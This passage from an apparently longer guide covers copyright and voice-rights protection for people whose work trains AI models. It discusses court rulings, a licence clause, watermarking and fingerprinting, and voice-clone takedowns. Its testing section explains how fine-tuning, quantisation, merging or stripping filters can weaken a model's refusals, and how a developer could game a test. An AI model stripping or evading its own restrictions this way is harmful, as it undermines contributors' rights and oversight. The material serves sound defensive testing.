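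The Suno case concerned six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found four kinds of infringement: copying the songs for training, reproducing them through memorisation in the model, making them available to the public by offering the model, and reproducing them in the outputs. The court reasoned that a model contains a song if someone can get the song back out of it. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail when they compress an image or a recording.

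The Munich court barred Suno from producing, without permission, outputs that closely imitate the six songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages. GEMA needed no contract with Suno. The court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions.

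The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge rejected this because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will leave some questions about AI and copyright in the UK unsettled, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

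The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. The Munich court heard about research that had recovered training material from models, and the songs themselves were recoverable. The London judge was considering a model that had learned from a very large number of photographs but, she found, did not store them. The difference is not only about the facts, though, because The Freelance describes the Munich ruling as directly contradicting the London one on whether a model can hold a copy.

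The Munich approach would give the novelist a claim that does not depend on the model licence. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that has memorised her book and fine-tunes it into a writing assistant. The start-up has no contract with her, and the developer may not own copyright in the weights. But if the weights contain a copy of her book, the start-up copied the book when it downloaded the model. She could then rely on her own copyright against the start-up, and perhaps against the site that hosts the file.

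The contributor would have to prove that the model contains a copy of her book, which may require testing both the released model and a fine-tuned version of it. The developer could also argue that she agreed to that copy when she licensed the book for training. Her contract should say that permission to train does not include permission to distribute a model from which others can recover her text.

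Under the London approach, she would have to wait for the output. She could still act against someone who published her chapters, but getting the model withdrawn would be harder. The operator may still be unable to blame the user or the machine. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). The opinion does not bind the court, but it favours making operators responsible for preventing copied output.

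### A clause for the narrator

The narrator's company could use the following clause in its contract with her and in every later licence. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the relevant law.

> (1) "The Replica" means any file or model that can produce the Narrator's voice and was made from the Company's files or recordings, including by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. (2) The Holder may use the Replica only if every use complies with the Voice Rules attached to this agreement. (3) The Holder may give the Replica to another person only after that person has signed an agreement containing this whole clause. The Holder must send the Narrator that person's name within 14 days. (4) The Holder may not train a voice model on the Replica's recordings, or supply them to anyone for that purpose, without the Narrator's written consent. (5) The Narrator may enforce this clause directly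 against every Holder. (6) Permission to use the Replica ends 30 days after the Narrator withdraws it. It ends immediately if the Holder becomes insolvent or sells its business to a buyer that has not signed this clause. The Holder must then delete every copy and confirm this in writing. Finished audiobooks may stay on sale.

The second paragraph limits her permission to uses that follow her rules, which supports a right-of-publicity claim against a customer who breaks them. The third gives her a list of everyone who should have a copy, so she knows whom to notify when she withdraws. It also rules out a public open-weight release, because anonymous downloaders cannot sign. A company that wants such a release would have to leave her voice out of it.

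The performer might add a fixed payment for each recording that breaks the rules. It is hard to show how much money she lost because a character said a slur in her voice, and courts often enforce a sum agreed in advance if it is reasonable. The payment would also give each holder a reason to keep its filter working.

The clause still can't bind someone who never accepted it. If an employee of the game studio leaks the replica, the narrator can act against the studio for failing to protect it, but an anonymous person who finds the file has made no promise, and neither has a listener who buys a finished audiobook and clones her voice from it. To act against either of them, she would need publicity, replica or data-protection law, and would have to find out who they are and where they live.

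Paragraph 1 may also be broader in theory than in practice. It covers a model distilled from the company's recordings but not one trained on her older audiobooks, and the two could sound the same. To use the clause, she would have to show which recordings the model came from.

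## Testing persistence and tracing a breach

Before release, a developer can test whether a model still follows a contributor's restrictions after the changes other people are likely to make. If a breach appears later, the contributor has to trace it by linking a recording, passage or model to her own data. Both kinds of evidence are mostly statistical, and people often read too much into them.

### A test to run before release

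The same steps work for both contributors:

1. The parties agree on the written rule, the highest violation rate they will accept and the way they will check outputs. They do this before anyone runs the model, so that nobody can redefine a slur after seeing the results.
2. They write ordinary prompts, borderline prompts and deliberate attempts to break the rule. The narrator's borderline prompts might include place names that sound like slurs. An outside tester keeps some prompts secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.
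3. The tester measures how often the checker itself makes mistakes by mixing in known violations, such as 200 slurs in another speaker's voice. If the checker finds only 180, the true violation rate is probably about 11 percent higher than the measured one.
4. The tester runs every prompt on the model in the form others will receive, and counts the violations.
5. The developer makes modified copies of the model, and the tester repeats the test on each.
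6. The tester does the same with a model that never saw the contributor's data.

The table lists suggested changes for step 5. Some of the settings come from research on identifying copied models. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses the same merging ratios and quantisation levels, and *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tunes models for two passes through ordinary instruction data. The TAMPERBENCH software from Hossain and colleagues can automate the fine-tuning tests for language models.

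| Change | Settings to try | Likely cause if violations appear only after this change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the surrounding software | The same weights without the filter or standing instructions | The restriction was in the software, not the weights |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Two passes through several harmless datasets, with different random seeds | Training had suppressed the forbidden output without removing the ability |
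| Quantisation | 8 bits and 4 bits per weight | The model was only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply |
| Merging | The restricted model's share at 90 percent, then in steps down to 10 percent | The other model weakened the refusal or already contained the material |
| Distillation | One student that starts from random weights and one that starts from an existing model | If both fail, the teacher's outputs or the distillation text passed on the material; if only the second fails, its starting model probably had it |

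As in tests of unlearning, the comparison model from step 6 helps testers judge whether the contributor's data caused a failure. If the novelist's model breaks her rule 12 times in 3,000 attempts after fine-tuning, and the comparison model breaks it 11 times, the offending text probably came from the new training data or the prompts rather than her licensed files.

This comparison doesn't help with the narrator's ban on slurs, because a speech model can pronounce them without her recordings. The tester should compare each modified replica with the original to see how much of the refusal survived.

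### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability p on each prompt. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no violations, the bound on the violation rate is 0.1 percent. A model that breaks the rule once in 1,000 prompts would pass such a test about one time in 20. That model would produce about 1,000 violations in a million outputs.

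A clean test of 3,000 deliberate attempts is therefore just enough to check the narrator's limit of 1 in 1,000. Her limit for ordinary requests is 1 in 100,000, and checking that takes about 300,000 clean trials. At 20 seconds each, they would produce almost 1,700 hours of audio, so a speech-recognition program would have to do most of the checking.

The model's true violation rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the contract allows, the model will get through 3,000 trials without a violation only 22 percent of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it will pass 74 percent of the time. The parties could instead run about 4,750 trials and allow one violation, which gives the same upper bound. They have to choose before the test starts, because a developer that keeps adding trials after each failure will pass too often.

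The formula assumes independent trials. If the tester reads 100 scripts 30 times each, and the replica treats a script the same way every time, the 3,000 readings count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 3 percent.

The result of fine-tuning can also depend on the random seed, so a tester who wants to know how often fine-tuning breaks the restriction has to count runs as well as prompts. If five out of five runs are safe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of runs that break the restriction is still 45 percent. Getting this bound below 10 percent takes 29 runs, all safe.

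Even a very large test covers only the kinds of prompts and model changes that the tester sampled. If all the prompts were in English, the result doesn't bound the failure rate in Portuguese. Testing a model after fine-tuning on general instructions doesn't show how fine-tuning on a game studio's battle dialogue will affect the restrictions. Random prompts also don't represent the behavior of a political campaign, which will keep looking for a prompt that gets around the restrictions.

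### Finding a mark in a model

A contributor who wants to trace a model after release can watermark her data before she hands it over. A data watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but that leaves a measurable trace in a model trained on the data.

In one common method of watermarking text, a secret key selects a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each position. The language model writing the text favors green words, so they appear more often than they would by chance. A model trained on this text picks up a slight preference for the same choices.

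The contributor can then test a suspect model. The null hypothesis is that the model never trained on her marked text, in which case about 25 percent of the words it predicts should be green. In 10,000 independent predictions, she would expect 2,500 green words, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. She can reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level if she counts at least 2,572. A count of 2,650 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, meaning that a model that had not trained on her text would produce a count at least this high about three times in 10,000.

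The 5 percent level is also the false-alarm rate, so if she tests 1,000 innocent models from a sharing site, she should expect to flag about 50. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, she should flag a model only if its p-value is below 0.00005. She should also deposit her key with a third party before training starts, so nobody can say she searched for a key that happened to fit.

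### Marked data in federated training

In federated training, each party trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. A hospital could contribute this way without sharing its records, but it would not control what the server's operator did with the finished model.

In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) tested whether a contributor could later detect its own data in such a model. They simulated 30 contributors who fine-tuned three language models with 410 million to one billion weights. Two of the contributors used marked data, each with 3.3 percent of the total.

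When the server simply averaged everyone's changes, three of four existing watermarks were easy to detect. But a server can also discard unusual contributions, which is a normal defence against sabotage. The strictest such filter in the study, RandEigen, made all three undetectable. Huang and colleagues' own method, CAMOMARK, disguises the marked contribution to resemble the others. Its mark was detectable in all six combinations of model and dataset, but with p-values from 0.004 to 0.046, some results only just met the 5 percent level.

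The researchers then tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the model again, pruning it (setting the smallest weights to zero) or distilling it. The table shows how often the p-value stayed below 0.05.

| Later change | One contributor's mark (3.3% of data) | Both contributors' marks together (6.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 22 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Pruning | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
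| Distillation | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The second column requires the two contributors to share their keys and test their data together. A mark too weak to detect alone may be detectable when several people combine their evidence, which is a good reason for authors or performers to organise testing through a union.

The distillation result is weaker than it looks because the student started as a copy of the marked model, so its weights already contained the mark. The study also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate well, because the researchers chose keys that gave a p-value of about 0.5 before training. To measure it, a contributor would need to try her key on many unrelated models.

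### Marks that pass through distillation

*TextSeal* (2026) gives better evidence that a watermark can pass from a teacher model to a student. The researchers fine-tuned a student, based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B, on reasoning that a teacher had generated with one of three watermarks. All three were clearly detectable in the student. A company could mark its hosted model's answers this way and later test models it suspects of copying them. However, the test needs access to the student's predictions, which a competitor's hosted service may not reveal.

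These methods need a language model to write the marked text, so they don't suit a novelist, who won't want a machine to rewrite her books. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method that instead makes small edits that preserve the meaning but cause randomly chosen pairs of words to appear together more often. It detects this pattern from a model's generated text alone. The detection test gave a p-value below 0.01 after fine-tuning, and the method still worked when marked text made up less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

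The novelist could put such edits in only the copy she gives the developer. A mark in a suspect model would then point to the licensed file rather than a pirated scan. But her books would be a far smaller share of a large model's original training data, so the mark may be too weak to detect there.

Another kind of test leaves the prose unchanged and checks whether a model predicts the contributor's text better than similar text it has never seen. A fair comparison is hard to find, since a model may predict one book better just because its style is more common. The novelist can solve this by writing 20 versions of a short note for the copyright page and choosing one at random for the developer's copy. If the model never trained on that copy, the chosen version has only a 1 in 20 chance of being the one it predicts best. One note may be too little for a model to remember, so she could repeat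 this in every book and combine the results.

### Identifying a copied model

A model fingerprint identifies a particular model and its derivatives. The narrator's company could use one to show that an unlicensed voice app runs on its replica. Some fingerprints are measurements of the weights or of the numbers a model computes. Others are secret pairs of prompts and answers that the developer trains into the model before release, so a tester can also check for them in a hosted service.

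Weight-based fingerprints can survive a lot of fine-tuning. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint of Llama 2 stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning badly damaged the model's performance. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that another weight-based fingerprint lost almost all its similarity after pruning.

Fingerprints triggered by secret prompts have mixed results too. In *KinGuard*'s tests, ordinary fine-tuning erased one such fingerprint and made another unreliable, and merging quickly erased both. The paper's own method trains in a body of knowledge instead of a fixed answer, and its detection rate stayed near 100 percent in every merge tested. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning and that they remained effective after quantisation.

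Distillation is harder to trace because the student model receives none of the teacher model's weights. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint tied to a subject area. This fingerprint passed to a student when only 5 percent of the student's training data concerned that subject. Five other fingerprints failed in every distillation test. All these results concern language models and come from the methods' developers, so a voice company would have to run its own tests.

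A company that licenses a replica to several studios could give each studio's copy a different fingerprint. If one copy leaks, the fingerprint shows which studio it came from. The narrator could then rely on the contract with that studio, even if she never finds the person who uploaded the file.

### Proving use and proving a breach

The novelist agreed to training, so detecting a watermark from her licensed copy would prove only that the developer trained on it, as she allowed. To prove a breach, she needs an output that contains at least 50 consecutive words from one of her books or closely copies a longer passage.

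Such an output doesn't prove where the model got the text. The user may have pasted it in, or the model may have learned it from a pirated copy. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data watermark | The model trained on the marked data | Whether the training was allowed and whether any output broke the rule |
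| Model fingerprint | The model derives from the company's model | Who changed it and what it has produced |
| Forbidden output | Someone produced what the rule forbids | Which model produced it, and from whose data |
| Voice match | The recording resembles the contributor | Whether it is her, a clone of her or someone who sounds like her |

The contributor often needs to combine several kinds of evidence. If the narrator finds a recording of a slur in her voice, she should save it with its address and the date. If she can use the app that made it, she should also record the prompt and settings and try to produce the slur again. A fingerprint could then link the app to her company's replica. Without that link, she may still have a claim against whoever published the recording, but she can't show that her company let the replica leak.

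### Matching a voice

A speaker-recognition model can search a platform for possible clones, but a match alone is weak evidence. Suppose a platform has 10,000 voices, five of which are clones of the narrator, and the search wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. Even if it finds all five clones, fewer than 5 percent of its matches will be correct, because it will also flag about 100 other voices. A person has to check the matches and look for other evidence, such as the narrator's name in the title or a sample from one of her audiobooks.

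The radio host David Greene's lawsuit against Google shows how uncertain evidence about a model's training data can be. Greene alleges that a synthetic male voice in Google's NotebookLM imitates him. According to the AI Incident Database, his complaint cites an analysis that gave 53 to 60 percent confidence that his voice had trained the model. Google calls the claim baseless and says the voice is based on a paid actor. Resemblance can't settle the dispute, because two people can sound alike. Google's records of the actor's sessions would be much stronger evidence.

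Mouron (2026), in *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle*, points out that rights in a voice depend on being able to connect it to its owner, and that this connection is less obvious than with a face. Mouron's example is Françoise Cadol, the French voice of the video game heroine Lara Croft since 1996. In 2025 a collection of *Tomb Raider* games included new lines in an AI clone of her voice. The publisher removed them after she sent a formal demand. Cadol's long association with the role made her voice easy to identify, but a less famous narrator may need to document her work carefully.

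### How French actors had their clones removed

In January 2026, eight French dubbing actors sent formal letters to two US platforms, VoiceDub and Fish Audio, demanding that they remove clones of the actors' voices and pay each actor €20,000. A court officer had documented the models, according to Particle.news' *Eight French Dubbing Actors Serve U.S. AI Firms Over Alleged Voice Cloning*. This was a sensible precaution, since removing a model can also remove the evidence needed to claim damages.

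VoiceDub removed the clones in February, and Fish Audio agreed in the spring to remove 47 models, as del Amo (2026) recounts in *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA*. Another 17 actors joined the original eight. The OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* counts the 47 models across both platforms rather than Fish Audio alone. The platforms took the models down after receiving letters, without a court order, and in November the actors were still seeking the money. Their lawyer, Jonathan Elkaim, hopes for a ruling that would make later cases easier.

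Fish Audio now publishes instructions for people who find their voice on its site. Fish Audio (2026) asks for government-issued identification and proof that the voice is theirs, such as professional credits, press coverage or a contract, and won't act on a message that merely says "this sounds like me". An agent with a signed authorisation can file for an actor. In July the company added a faster procedure that includes a check of the person's voice. The narrator can prepare by keeping her credits and contracts together and giving her union or agent written permission to act for her.

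Removing a cloned voice model from a platform stops people from using it there, but someone can upload the voice again. Sources in the Spanish dubbing industry told del Amo that dozens of voices had been cloned, and that platforms usually delete the clones when notified but they soon reappear. Fish Audio says its instant cloning needs as little as ten seconds of audio. Its more accurate professional clones require a live check of the voice's owner, so requiring the same check for instant clones would be a simple protection.

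A platform also can't remove a model from someone's own computer. *Cloner une voix depuis son PC n'a jamais été aussi simple !* (Duc, 2026) describes VoiceStudio, a free open-source application that clones voices locally. Its users don't need an account that a platform could close.

Recordings already made with a voice model also remain in circulation, and the contributor has to pursue them separately. The French actor Denis Podalydès went to court after an anonymous YouTuber posted videos in which an AI copy of his voice read texts aloud. Deleting the voice model would not have taken down those videos. Krug (2026) reports in *Denis Podalydès* that the actor won a first victory in July 2026.
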